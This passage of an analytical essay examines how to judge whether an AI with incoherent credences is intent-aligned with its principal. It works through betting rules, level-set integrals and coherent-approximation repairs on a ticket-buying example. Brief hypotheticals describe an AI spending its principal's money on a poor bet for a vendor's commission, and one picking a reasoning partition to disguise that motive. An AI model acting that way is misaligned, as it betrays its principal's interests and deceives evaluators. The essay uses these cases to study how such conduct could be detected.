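$$0.6 \times 28 - 0.2 \times 72 = 2.4,$$

and declining scores 0, so an aligned assistant buys the ticket.

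### Hedden's proposal and Ramsey's Thesis

One might object that 2.4 isn't an expected utility, since the weights don't sum to 1. Brian Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, replies that the formula still returns a number, which he offers to call "schmexpected utility" if the usual name is reserved for coherent agents. More importantly, he thinks the formula is just as sensible a way to judge an act when the agent's credences are incoherent, because it still adds up the values of the act's possible outcomes, giving each more weight the more confident the agent is that the act will lead to it.

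Hedden was writing about rationality in general and criticizing the Dutch book argument, which concludes that incoherent credences are irrational. But his defense applies fairly easily to alignment, because an AI with incoherent credences can still give more weight to what it finds more likely when it acts for its principal.

The Dutch book argument relies instead on de Finetti's rule for pricing bets, under which the fair price is the credence times the stake. Richard Pettigrew (2018) calls this rule *Ramsey's Thesis* in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. The agent must buy a bet that costs less than its fair price, must refuse one that costs more, and may do either if the price is fair. By this rule the ticket is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 to the assistant, so the assistant should decline to buy it at 72.

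The two rules always agree for coherent credences. They disagree here because they treat the price of the ticket differently, as Alexander Pruss (2014) explains in a blog post about a similar bet. The assistant will pay 72 whether or not it rains. Ramsey's Thesis counts this as a certain cost of 72, which is more than 60. The formula multiplies the cost by the credence in each state and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 72 + 0.2 × 72 = 57.6. That is less than 60, and the difference is the 2.4 we started with.

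Hedden works out the price at which the formula is indifferent. For a bet that pays 1 if a proposition $X$ is true, it is

$$\frac{c(X)}{c(X) + c(\text{not-}X)}.$$

For the assistant, this is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the formula favors buying the ticket at any price below 75. The formula conflicts with Ramsey's Thesis at prices between 60 and 75.

One could try to settle the conflict by defining credences in terms of bets. On this view, to have credence 0.6 in rain just is to regard 60 as the fair price for the ticket, so Ramsey's Thesis can't be wrong. Hedden sees no reason to give betting this special status. Credences guide all kinds of behavior, and he prefers one general theory of how they do so to a theory with a separate clause for bets. Pruss adds a case in which the betting definition gives the wrong answer. Alice uses one probability function to value gambles that pay exactly one unit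 or nothing, and a second to value all other gambles. Real gambles almost never have exactly two payoffs (even the date of payment makes a small difference), so the second function governs nearly everything she does. But under the betting definition, her credences would be given by the first. The definition also fits AI systems poorly when an examiner has read their credences from their answers to questions, since no betting was involved.

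### Cases where the two rules conflict

Pettigrew compares the rules on several examples. One concerns Cináed, who has the same credences as the purchasing assistant. Someone offers Cináed 65 pounds for a bet on which he must pay out 100 if it rains. By Ramsey's Thesis he has to accept, because 65 is more than 60. By the formula, selling scores

$$0.6 \times (-35) + 0.2 \times 65 = -8,$$

so he should refuse. Pettigrew uses this case only to show that the rules conflict, and it doesn't seem to favor either of them. Cináed's credences leave 0.2 unaccounted for. If all of that belongs with "no rain", the chance of rain is 0.6 and 65 is a good price. If it should be shared out in proportion to his existing credences, the chance of rain is 0.75 and 65 is too little. Nothing in the two numbers settles which is right.

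Pettigrew thinks the formula is clearly more sensible than Ramsey's Thesis when an agent has credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation. Ramsey's Thesis requires the agent to pay 98 pounds for a bet that returns 100 if the proposition is true, while the formula permits paying at most 50. He reasons that the agent is equally confident of both outcomes and would be risking 98 pounds to gain 2.

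The example of Dima and Esther supports Ramsey's Thesis. Both have credence 0 that it won't rain tomorrow, but Dima has credence 0.01 that it will, while Esther has credence 0.99. The expected-utility formula gives the losing outcome no weight, so any chance of a gain justifies the bet, and both should pay anything up to 100 pounds for a bet that returns 100 pounds if it rains. But if Dima refused to pay 99 pounds because she thought rain was only 1% likely, most people would find her refusal reasonable. By Ramsey's Thesis, she should pay no more than 1 pound, and Esther no more than 99.

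These verdicts arise because, when there are only two states, the formula depends only on the ratio between the credences, while Ramsey's Thesis depends only on how high one of them is. Dima's credence in rain is tiny, but this makes no difference to the formula's verdict because her credence in no rain is zero. The agent with credence 0.99 in both states has a strong reason to expect a loss, but this makes no difference under Ramsey's Thesis, which uses only the credence in the proposition that pays.

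Pettigrew suggests that Ramsey's Thesis appeals to us because the people we meet, though rarely coherent, usually become less confident in a proposition as they become more confident in its negation. The thesis loses that appeal for agents whose credences don't follow this pattern. He has some sympathy for a compromise that uses Ramsey's Thesis only for bets where the agent has positive credence in the proposition and zero credence in its negation, and uses the expected-utility formula for all other bets. The assistant's credence in no rain is 0.2 rather than zero, so under this compromise the formula applies and the assistant should buy the ticket.

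Ramsey's Thesis has a more serious problem as a test of alignment. Buying the ticket for 72 leaves the principal 28 better off if it rains and 72 worse off if it doesn't. Selling, for 28, a bet that pays 100 if it doesn't rain has the same payoffs. But the assistant's credence in no rain is 0.2, so by Ramsey's Thesis that bet is worth only 20. The assistant must therefore sell the bet, even though it must refuse the ticket. A vendor could decide which act counts as aligned by rewording the offer, without changing the principal's payoffs. The formula gives 2.4 under both descriptions.

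### Permitting either choice

Pettigrew first suggests that an incoherent agent may follow either rule, since both have intuitive support. He proposes this to rescue the Dutch book argument, on which credences would then be irrational if they merely *permit* a series of choices that is certain to lose. Applied to alignment, this would mean that the assistant passes whether it buys the ticket for 72 or declines it.

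The permissive test still rules out some choices. At a price of 50 both rules require the assistant to buy, and at 90 both require it to decline. But the test becomes weaker as the credences become more incoherent. The agent with two credences of 0.99 could buy or decline at any price from 50 to 99, and Dima could do either at any price from 1 to 100. Suppose an AI in Dima's position pays 99 of its principal's money for a bet that it thinks has a 1% chance of winning, because the vendor pays it a commission. The permissive test wouldn't catch this. An evaluator using it would be least able to detect bad motives in the systems with the most incoherent beliefs.

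### The choice of partition

So far the formula has had only one partition to work with, rain and no rain. Pettigrew's most damaging example for the formula gives Cináed a choice of two. Cináed must pay 4 pounds either for Bet 1, which returns 10 if it rains, or for Bet 2, which returns 10 if it doesn't. He can't refuse both. His credences are:

| | Windy | Not windy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
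| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The overall credences are what he gives when he thinks only about rain, and they don't match the sums of the others. Whichever bet he chooses, he gains 6 if he wins and loses 4 if he doesn't. If he uses the two-way partition, he gets

- Bet 1: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2
- Bet 2: 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0

and should choose Bet 1. If he uses the four-way partition, rain has a total weight of 0.4 and no rain has 0.6. He gets

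- Bet 1: 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0
- Bet 2: 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2

and should choose Bet 2. (Pettigrew's text attaches these results to the wrong partitions, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

Suppose that an AI with these credences buys Bet 1 for its principal. The AI is aligned if we calculate the principal's expected utility over rain and no rain, because buying the bet maximizes it, but misaligned if we use the four combinations of rain and wind, because buying the bet does not. The act, the credences and the principal's interests are the same in both calculations, and the wind doesn't affect what the principal receives. Rescaling the credences within a partition wouldn't change either result, because both sets already sum to 1.

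The ticket example has the same problem. Suppose the purchasing assistant has credence 0.6 in rain, but only 0.25 in heavy rain and 0.25 in light rain. Over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, buying the ticket scores 0.5 × 28 − 0.2 × 72 = −0.4, so the assistant should decline. A gap of 0.1 between its credence in rain and the sum of its credences in heavy and light rain is enough to reverse the decision. Real models have similar but smaller gaps, as in Andrews and Sarkar's stock example.

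Hedden notices this problem and gives another example, in which an agent has credence 0.2 in each of three exclusive possibilities A, B and C, but 0.8 in "B or C". An act that gains 3 if A is true and loses 1 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.2 if the agent counts B and C separately, and −0.2 if it treats "B or C" as a single outcome. Hedden sees no need to change the formula, because he thinks the credences are irrational. Both ways of listing the outcomes are legitimate, he argues, so the credences commit the agent both to doing the act and to not doing it.

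Hedden's reply is plausible as an account of rationality. Pettigrew prefers to weaken the formula so that the agent may choose any act that maximizes expected utility on some partition, but he accepts that Hedden's reply is available. But the reply is not enough for a definition of intent alignment, which is supposed to classify acts. Knowing that the AI's credences are irrational doesn't tell the evaluator whether the AI was trying to help when it bought Bet 1, which is what Christiano's definition depends on.

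### Which partition should count

One repair is to call an act aligned if it maximizes the principal's expected utility on *some* partition. Both of Cináed's bets then pass. The test still excludes any act that is worse than an available alternative in every state, provided that both acts are evaluated on the same partition, no credence is negative, and at least one is positive. But an act chosen for the wrong reasons can easily pass. An AI that picks Bet 1 for a commission passes if any way of dividing up the weather favors Bet 1, and the more incoherent its credences are, the more likely such a division is to exist.

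Requiring the act to score highest on *every* partition has the opposite fault. Neither of Cináed's bets meets this requirement, and he has to buy one of them, so an AI in his position would be misaligned whatever it did. Pettigrew rejects this kind of demand as a requirement of rationality because nobody can be required to do two things that can't logically both be done. It is at least as bad in a definition of alignment, where it would treat a flaw in the AI's beliefs as a flaw in its motives. Scoring highest on every partition is still useful as a sufficient condition. If the ticket cost 20, buying it would score 44 over rain and no rain, and 36 with rain split in two. An evaluator who could find no partition on which another option scored higher could pass the assistant without choosing between partitions.

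The third option, which is closest to Christiano's idea, is to use the partition that the AI itself used. If the AI considered only whether it would rain and bought Bet 1, it did what looked best for its principal given what it considered. But this requires the evaluator to know how the AI divided up the possibilities, and there may be no fact about that, since a language model can buy Bet 1 without calculating anything. Even if the AI writes out a partition in its reasoning, it may have chosen that partition for the wrong purpose. For example, an AI that earned a commission on Bet 2 could bring up the wind because doing so gives Bet 2 the higher expected utility. To exclude this, we would have to require the AI to choose its partition in a sincere attempt to help, but then the definition would rely on the notion of trying that the formula was meant to replace.

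It would be better if the decision itself determined the partition. Pruss considers two such rules in his 2014 post. The first gives each option its own partition, the coarsest on which that option's payoff is constant within each cell. The second uses one partition for all the options, the coarsest on which every option's payoff is constant within each cell.

Scoring each option over its own partition can lead to very bad choices. Suppose the purchasing assistant has credence 0.6 in rain, 0.2 in no rain, and 1 in "rain or no rain". It can get its principal 80 for sure, or else 95 if it rains and 94 if it doesn't. The partition for the sure option has only one cell, "rain or no rain", so that option scores 1 × 80 = 80. The other option scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 94 = 75.8. The assistant therefore takes the 80, which leaves its principal at least 14 worse off whatever the weather.

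Pettigrew proves that this can happen to almost any incoherent agent that uses separate partitions. If an agent's credences sum to $x$ on one partition and to a larger number $y$ on another, we can build an option A whose payoffs on the first partition are all slightly below $y$, and an option B whose payoffs on the second are all slightly above $x$. A is better than B in every state, but the agent prefers B because A scores less than $x$ times $y$ and B scores more. The exceptions are agents whose credences sum to the same total on every partition, which means that their credences are a probability function multiplied by some constant of at most 1. The assistant would be an exception if all its credences were 80% of what they should be, including a credence of 0.8 in "rain or no rain". The formula would then work, and the assistant would behave exactly as if it were coherent with credence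 0.75 in rain.

A shared partition avoids the bad choice in this example. The sure 80 now scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 = 64 and loses to 75.8. The rule also gives a single answer to Cináed's problem. The payoffs depend only on rain, so he should use the two-way partition and choose Bet 1. But a tiny change in the payoffs can reverse this answer. If Bet 1 paid a penny more in windy weather, its payoffs would depend on the wind too, and Cináed would have to use the four-way partition. Bet 1's score would drop from 2 to almost 0, and Bet 2 would win. An extra penny for Bet 1 shouldn't be a reason to choose Bet 2, and such small differences will be common because real outcomes are rarely exactly equal in value.

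### Pruss's level-set integrals

Pruss later found a way to compute expectations that doesn't jump like this. In *Expected utility and inconsistent credences* (2019) he contrasts the usual sum, in which the agent multiplies each possible payoff by its credence in getting exactly that payoff, with a method he calls the *level set* integral, which uses the agent's credence in getting *more* than a given amount. One version of it, which he describes in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, starts from the worst payoff and works upward. If an act's possible payoffs in increasing order are $y_1, \dots, y_m$, its value is

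$$y_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} (y_{i+1} - y_i)\; c(\text{payoff} > y_i).$$

The agent is sure of getting at least $y_1$, so that amount counts in full. Each further increase is weighted by the agent's credence that it will get more than the previous amount. For coherent credences, the result is ordinary expected utility.

Pruss illustrates the difference with an agent who has credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails, and 1 in "heads or tails". Both methods value a guaranteed 100 dollars at 100. If the payment changes to 99 dollars on heads and 101 on tails, the usual sum falls to 0.01 × 99 + 0.01 × 101 = 2 dollars, while the level-set method gives 99 + 2 × 0.01 = 99.02. In general, the level-set values of two acts never differ by more than the largest difference between their payoffs. By the level-set method, Cináed's Bet 1 is worth −4 + 10 × 0.6 = 2 and Bet 2 is worth 0, so an extra penny can't change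 their order.

The method requires *monotone* credences: the agent is never more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. This requirement is much weaker than coherence, and the purchasing assistant meets it if it is certain that it will either rain or not. Pruss proves that an agent with monotone credences never values an act above one that is better in every state. He develops the method as a reply to the Dutch book argument in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021), but in *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (2020) he found that it can still guarantee that an agent ends up worse off over two successive choices.

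On the ticket, the level-set method gives −72 + 100 × 0.6 = −12, so the assistant should decline. But Pruss also has another version, which starts from zero, counting gains upward and losses downward. That version gives 28 × 0.6 − 72 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the assistant should buy. He calls the version that starts from the worst payoff *shifted* and the one that starts from zero *split*. The following table shows how they and the earlier rules price a bet that pays 100 on rain, for an assistant with credences of 0.6 and 0.2:

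| Rule | Buys below | Sells above | Ticket at 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, over rain and no rain | 75 | 75 | Buy |
| Ramsey's Thesis | 60 | 60 | Decline |
| Level-set integral, split | 75 | 75 | Buy |
| Level-set integral, shifted | 60 | 80 | Decline |

Pruss argues for the shifted version on the grounds that utility has no natural zero point. If we add 72 to every payoff, the assistant chooses between a gamble that pays 100 or nothing and a guaranteed 72. The decision is the same, except that the principal starts with 72 more. Under the split version, the gamble is now worth 60 and the guaranteed amount 72, so the assistant switches from buying to declining. Under the shifted version, declining is better by 12 both before and after the change.

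The shifted version also makes the assistant cautious about its missing 0.2 of credence. The assistant won't buy the bet for more than 60 or sell it for less than 80, so it would refuse the Dutch book described earlier, which begins with selling a bet on rain for 60. When credences sum to more than 1, however, the shifted version leads to reckless choices. The agent with credence 0.99 in a proposition and in its negation would pay 98 for a bet that returns 100, the same choice that counted against Ramsey's Thesis.

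The method also requires credences in combined events such as "the payoff is above 50", so an agent needs 64 credences rather than six to evaluate every possible gamble on one roll of a die. Pruss expects many irrational agents to fail monotonicity, in which case his guarantees don't hold. The value computed for a combination of bets also doesn't always equal the sum of the values computed for each bet. John Norton, whose view Pruss discusses, holds that quantities like these fail the minimal conditions for being expectations.

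Pruss writes in one post that there are several ways to connect an inconsistent agent's credences with the values it puts on gambles, and that none of them seems privileged, since even his favorite comes in two versions. In another post, Pruss (2019) counts five procedures for deciding on a series of bets, all equivalent for coherent agents but different for incoherent ones.

This is a serious problem for the belief-relative criterion. Suppose two purchasing assistants both have credences of 0.6 and 0.2, and both are sincerely trying to make money for their principals. One uses the ordinary formula and buys the ticket, while the other uses the shifted level-set integral and declines. If the criterion includes only the ordinary formula, it counts the second assistant as misaligned because of how it calculates expected utility. So when an AI's credences are incoherent, those credences and its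 principal's utilities don't determine what the AI should do. The definition also has to specify a method of calculation, or accept any reasonable method and count both assistants as aligned.

Pruss describes the level-set method as "harm reduction" for agents with inconsistent credences. A commenter on his post asked whether someone who knew their credences were inconsistent would do better to reconcile them than to calculate with them. Pruss agreed, but asked about agents who don't know. An AI may well not know that its credences are inconsistent, but an evaluator who has measured the inconsistency could reconcile them on the AI's behalf before applying the formula.

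## Replacing the AI's credences with the nearest coherent ones

An evaluator who reconciles an AI's credences on its behalf should change them as little as possible, since the aim is still to judge the AI by its own beliefs. This suggests a revised criterion, on which an AI is intent-aligned if its choice maximizes the principal's expected utility under the coherent credences closest to the ones it actually has. Let $c$ be the AI's actual credences and let $D(p,c)$ measure how far a coherent function $p$ lies from them. The *nearest coherent approximation* is

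$$c^* = \arg\min_{p\ \text{coherent}} D(p,c),$$

and an aligned AI chooses an act that maximizes $\sum_s c^*(s)\,U_H(a,s)$.

If the AI's credences are already coherent, $c^*$ equals $c$ and nothing changes, however inaccurate they are.

The method comes from work on combining forecasts. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe a "coherent approximation principle" that Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed in 2006 for panels of experts. Experts often give incoherent forecasts. In one illustration, a judge gives probability 0 to one event and 0.6 to that event occurring together with another. Averaging the judges' numbers doesn't remove such errors, so Osherson and Vardi looked for the coherent forecasts with the smallest total squared difference from the judges' forecasts. In their experiments on real forecasts,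 this made the panel members' forecasts more accurate.

### Two measures of distance

Squared difference is only one way to measure distance. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares it with another popular measure. The *squared Euclidean distance* is

$$\mathrm{SED}(p,c) = \sum_{X} \bigl(p(X)-c(X)\bigr)^2,$$

and the *generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

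$$\mathrm{GKL}(p,c) = \sum_{X} \Bigl(p(X)\log\frac{p(X)}{c(X)} - p(X) + c(X)\Bigr).$$

The GKL divergence comes from information theory, where it measures the information gained in moving from $c$ to $p$. The last two terms allow for credences that don't sum to 1.

The purchasing assistant has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Let $x$ be its repaired credence in rain, so that its repaired credence in no rain is $1-x$. The squared distance is $(x-0.6)^2 + (0.8-x)^2$, which is smallest halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, at $x = 0.7$. For GKL, setting the derivative to zero gives

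$$\log\frac{x}{0.6} = \log\frac{1-x}{0.2},$$

so $x/0.6 = (1-x)/0.2$ and $x = 0.75$. The repaired credences are therefore (0.7, 0.3) by squared distance and (0.75, 0.25) by GKL.

On any partition, the squared-distance repair adds the same amount to every credence, while the GKL repair multiplies every credence by the same factor. (With three or more possibilities, adding the same amount can push a credence below zero, and the rule then needs a correction.) The assistant's credences in rain and no rain sum to 0.8, so the squared-distance repair adds 0.1 to each, while the GKL repair divides the missing 0.2 in proportion to the original credences.

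The difference decides whether the assistant should buy the ticket for 72. Buying scores

$$0.7 \times 28 - 0.3 \times 72 = -2$$

after the squared-distance repair, and

$$0.75 \times 28 - 0.25 \times 72 = 3$$

after the GKL repair. An assistant that buys the ticket is misaligned by one measure of distance and aligned by the other.

The GKL repair also gives the same verdict as the unrepaired formula, which scored buying at 2.4. Dividing both credences by 0.8 divides every act's score by 0.8, so the same act still scores highest. The ranking of acts is likewise unchanged on any other single partition, so an evaluator who repairs by GKL on a single partition gets the same answer as Hedden's proposal, including its odd results. For example, Dima, who has credence 0.01 in rain and 0 in no rain, becomes certain of rain. Squared distance gives her a credence of 0.505 in rain, which is less extreme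 but still far from 0.01.

For two credences $a$ and $b$ in a proposition and its negation, the two repairs differ by

$$\frac{(a-b)(1-a-b)}{2(a+b)}.$$

The repairs differ by 0.05 for the assistant, but the difference shrinks as the sum of the credences approaches 1. With credences of 0.65 and 0.3, the repairs differ by less than one percentage point. In practice, many differences may be small. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measured coherence using a three-valued version of probability theory. For any model and subject area, it found that at most 0.21% of the pairs it tested were exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so. If so, the choice of distance would matter mainly when a decision is close, as it is for a ticket priced at 72.

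### Reasons to prefer one distance

Pettigrew justifies using the closest coherent function by a principle of "minimal mutilation", on which someone with flawed credences should remove the flaw with as little change as possible. The principle doesn't specify how to measure change, and Pettigrew surveys arguments for both squared distance and GKL. One argument for squared distance is that it seems natural for the distance between two credence functions to be the same in both directions, and squared distance is the only member of the standard family (the additive Bregman divergences) with this property. One argument for GKL is that an agent who learns something and moves to the nearest credences that fit the new evidence will update by the usual Bayesian rules if it measures nearness by GKL. Squared distance leads to other rules with undesirable features.

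He also shows that the choice of distance measure is tied to how one averages. If an AI's credences change with the wording of a question, an evaluator may want to average its answers across several wordings and then repair the result, or repair each answer first. With ordinary averages, the order makes no difference for squared distance, but it does for GKL. Suppose an AI's credences in rain and no rain are 0.6 and 0.2 under one wording, and 0.4 and 0.6 under another. Repairing by GKL and then averaging gives a credence of 0.575 in rain, but averaging and then repairing gives about 0.556. With GKL, the averages must be geometric for the order not to matter.

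These considerations are reasonable for a statistician, but they seem irrelevant to intent alignment. Whether an assistant was trying to help its principal can't depend on whether distances should be symmetric.

### The argument from accuracy

A better argument for moving to the nearest coherent function is that doing so guarantees an improvement in accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the truth, so a higher credence in a true proposition is more accurate. Joel Predd and five co-authors proved in 2009 that, for every distance in the family that includes squared distance and GKL, the nearest coherent function is more accurate than the incoherent one whatever happens. Direction can matter when the distance isn't symmetric. The theorem requires minimizing the distance from the coherent function to the actual credences, and Pettigrew notes that minimizing in the other direction doesn't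 guarantee greater accuracy.

The theorem measures accuracy with the same distance that selects the repair, as the distance from the truth to the credences. For squared distance this is the Brier score, on which lower is better. The following table gives the inaccuracy of the assistant's credences before and after each repair:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Brier, if it rains | Brier, if it doesn't | GKL, if it rains | GKL, if it doesn't |
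|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.6, 0.2 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.311 | 1.409 |
| SED repair: 0.7, 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.980 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| GKL repair: 0.75, 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.288 | 1.386 |

Whether or not it rains, each repair does better than the original credences by its own measure, but not by the other repair's measure. The GKL repair has a worse Brier score than the original credences if it stays dry, and the squared-distance repair does worse than them on the GKL measure if it rains.

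The accuracy argument doesn't settle whether the assistant should buy the ticket, even if we consider all the coherent functions that improve on its credences whatever happens, rather than only the nearest one. On the Brier score, these functions have a credence in rain between about 0.684 and 0.707, so the assistant would decline the ticket if it adopted any of them. On the GKL measure, they have a credence between about 0.733 and 0.756, so it would buy. The argument gives the assistant a reason to become coherent, but we must choose a measure of accuracy before we can use the argument to work out what the assistant should then do for its principal.

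### Which propositions to repair

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the coherent credences for any list of propositions as a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner represents one way the propositions could turn out true or false together, and each face corresponds to an inequality that coherent credences must satisfy. For "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the solid is a tetrahedron. One face corresponds to the rule that "warm and rainy" can't be more probable than "warm", and another to the rule that the probabilities of "warm" and "rainy" can't add up to more than 1 plus the probability of "warm and rainy". Incoherent credences are a point outside the solid, and repairing them means moving to the nearest point in it.

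Hess and Levine prove that, for a broad class of distances, exactly one coherent point is nearest, provided that some coherent point is at a finite distance. (The largest single difference, which Andrews and Sarkar use to measure incoherence, can leave several points tied.) So once we fix such a distance and the list of propositions, the revised criterion has a definite answer. The unrepaired formula's answer could change with the partition. After the repair, the credences in heavy and light rain add up to the credence in rain, so the expected utility is the same however we divide the possibilities.

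But it still matters which credences we repair. Suppose again that the assistant has credence 0.25 in heavy rain, 0.25 in light rain, 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. If we use GKL to repair only the credences in rain and no rain, the repaired credence in rain is 0.75, and the assistant should buy the ticket. If we repair all four together, it is about 0.686, and the assistant should decline. With squared distance, the repaired credence in rain also falls, from 0.7 to 0.66. So the assistant's credences in heavy and light rain affect what counts as acting in the principal's interest, even though the principal's payoff doesn't depend on whether the rain is heavy or light.

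Counting the same opinion twice can also change the result. If the evaluator asks about "rain" and "wet weather", means the same thing by both, and gets 0.6 each time, squared distance gives that opinion double weight, and the repaired credence in rain drops from 0.7 to about 0.667. Hess and Levine discuss a related problem in combining experts' opinions. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of clouds has implied a 30% chance of sun, and it shouldn't matter whether she also states the second figure. They call this requirement content invariance and note that simply adding up a distance for each stated credence violates it.

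Repairing everything the AI believes at once, with each proposition counted once, is NP-hard in general. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. Predd and colleagues explain that even checking whether a set of forecasts is coherent is at least as hard as checking whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The direct approach needs a number for every combination of truth values of the basic propositions, so 30 propositions require more than a billion numbers. A search algorithm that Osherson and Vardi designed for this problem took many hours on panels of reasonable size.

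Predd and colleagues found a faster method for the simple events people usually forecast, which combine at most two or three basic propositions. The method splits the problem into small groups of related forecasts and works through the groups repeatedly. It ran orders of magnitude faster on real data, but it only approximates the nearest coherent forecast.

A definition can be correct even if it is hard to apply. The belief-relative criterion can be hard to apply too, since even a coherent agent may have difficulty finding the best act. But the revised criterion requires an additional calculation that the AI may be unable to do. If a sincere assistant fails to act on $c^*$ because it couldn't compute $c^*$, the failure is due to limited competence, which Christiano wanted to be compatible with alignment.

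### Joshua's coin

The most serious objection to the repair is that the nearest coherent credences may be the wrong ones, even by the AI's own standards. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses an example from Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and James Joyce. Joshua is about to see a coin tossed. He knows that it has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and he knows nothing else relevant. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2.

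The nearest coherent credences to Joshua's are (0.5, 0.5), by both squared distance and GKL, because his two credences are equal and both measures treat them alike. His evidence supports (0.2, 0.8). Moving to (0.5, 0.5) would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, whereas moving to (0.2, 0.8) would raise it to 1.28 if the coin lands heads. But Joshua knows that heads is unlikely, and given the known chances, (0.2, 0.8) has an expected score of 0.32, much better than 0.5. Joyce responds that (0.5, 0.5) beats Joshua's credences however the coin lands, but that this gives him no reason to adopt it.

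Konek gives a decision in which this matters. Suppose that an AI in Joshua's position must choose F or G for its principal, with these payoffs:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

Given the known chances, F is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 and G is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6. If the AI reasons from its well-founded credence in heads and treats everything else as tails, it will choose G. After the repair, F is worth 3.5 and G is worth 2.5. Under the revised criterion, the AI is therefore misaligned if it chooses G and aligned if it chooses F, even though G is the better act for its principal given everything the AI knows about the coin.

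G is the better choice whenever the probability of heads is below one third. The repair raises the AI's credence in heads from 0.2 to 0.5, which is above that threshold. Its credence in tails needs to change instead. That credence would have to rise above two thirds to favor G, but the repair raises it only to 0.5.

The unrepaired formula also fails here. Using 0.2 for both states, it gives F a score of 1.4 and G a score of 1.0. The example still undermines the claim that the repair recovers what the AI really thinks, but it doesn't show that repairing the credences is worse than leaving them alone.

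A defender could say that we repaired too few of Joshua's credences. Joshua is also certain that the chance of heads is 0.2, and we ignored that credence. Including it isn't enough, because the probability axioms allow someone to be certain that the chance is 0.2 and still have credence 0.5 in heads. We also need the rule that credences should match known chances. If $c^*$ must satisfy both this rule and the axioms, the only candidate is (0.2, 0.8), and G meets the criterion.

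This works for Joshua, but few decisions involve known chances. To extend it, we would need rules for what other kinds of evidence support, and the criterion would increasingly judge the AI by what it *ought* to believe. For example, the assistant that booked the wrong hotel did so because it trusted a website. If the website was obviously unreliable, the evidence might have supported a quite different credence from the assistant's. An evaluator who substituted that credence would count an honest but gullible assistant as misaligned.

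### Staffel and Konek on approximating coherence

Konek argues against a view that Julia Staffel defends in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Staffel asks why it is better to be less incoherent if one will never be fully coherent. She answers that there is always some way to move incoherent credences toward coherence that is guaranteed to make them more accurate and also reduces the loss that a Dutch book can guarantee. Moving straight toward the closest coherent credences seems reasonable to her when a thinker has no other information about what to revise.

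Joshua does have other information, and as Konek acknowledges, Staffel says explicitly that her theory isn't meant to tell particular thinkers how to change their credences. So the example doesn't refute Staffel's view. It is a much bigger problem for a definition of alignment, because the revised criterion replaces every incoherent AI's credences with the nearest coherent ones, whatever its evidence.

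Konek argues, against Staffel, that a smaller guaranteed loss is not a good measure of practical value. Suppose Joshua moves his credences halfway to (0.5, 0.5), reaching (0.35, 0.35), or halfway to (0.2, 0.8), reaching (0.2, 0.5). Either change halves his guaranteed loss per unit staked, from 0.3 to 0.15, but by the known chances the second gives a better expected Brier score, 0.41 rather than 0.545. Konek also compares the coherent credences (0.5, 0.5) with the slightly incoherent (0.2, 0.794). Only the incoherent pair is open to a Dutch book, yet by the known chances Joshua does at least as well with it in every choice between two acts that depends on the toss, and sometimes better.

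Konek proposes to measure *guidance value* instead. In any choice between two acts, a credence recommends one of them, and this act may fall short of the best one available in the actual state. Averaging the shortfall over the choices an agent might face gives a score for the credence. Konek proves that if an agent has incoherent credences in a proposition and its negation, there is always a coherent pair such that a small step toward it is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and guidance value, as long as the two scores are similar enough. If they are too different, the guarantee can fail. For credences of 0.9 and 0.2, no step is guaranteed to improve both when accuracy is measured by the spherical score and guidance value by the logarithmic score, two common scoring rules.

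Konek acknowledges that he doesn't defend the similarity condition, proves the result only for a single proposition and its negation, and considers only choices between two acts with two possible outcomes. He thinks incoherent credences give no guidance in more complicated decisions, because there is no agreed way to extract an estimate from them. Even in a simple decision, his measure evaluates each credence separately. The purchasing assistant should decline the ticket if it goes by its credence of 0.6 in rain, but buy it if it goes by its credence of 0.2 in no rain, which taken alone implies 0.8 in rain.

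Konek's amendment strengthens the case for trying to make an AI more coherent, since an AI that guides its actions better is more useful to its principal. But the result shows only that some direction of change would be an improvement, and it concerns how well the AI's beliefs serve the principal, which is a question of competence. An evaluator can't use it to determine whether an AI that hasn't made the change was trying to help.

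### Treating reports as noisy readings

So far we have assumed that the incoherent numbers really are the AI's credences. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) starts instead from the idea that a person may have coherent underlying probabilities that become distorted when the person tries to state them. An investigator can then use the laws of probability to estimate the originals. The paper compares this to surveying, where measured angles and distances don't quite fit together and the surveyor uses the laws of geometry to estimate the land's actual shape.

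On this view, the choice of distance depends on what kind of errors the readings contain. If each reading is the true credence plus independent random noise of the same size, the most likely true credences are the coherent ones with the smallest squared distance from the readings. Lindley and colleagues often prefer to assume that the noise has constant size in log-odds, since people seem to be more precise near 0 and 1 than near a half. This gives the assistant a credence of about 0.71 in rain, and it should still decline. Hess and Levine derive another distance for the errors that arise when each reading is a frequency from a limited number of trials. So for noisy readings, which distance to use is a factual question that an evaluator could investigate.

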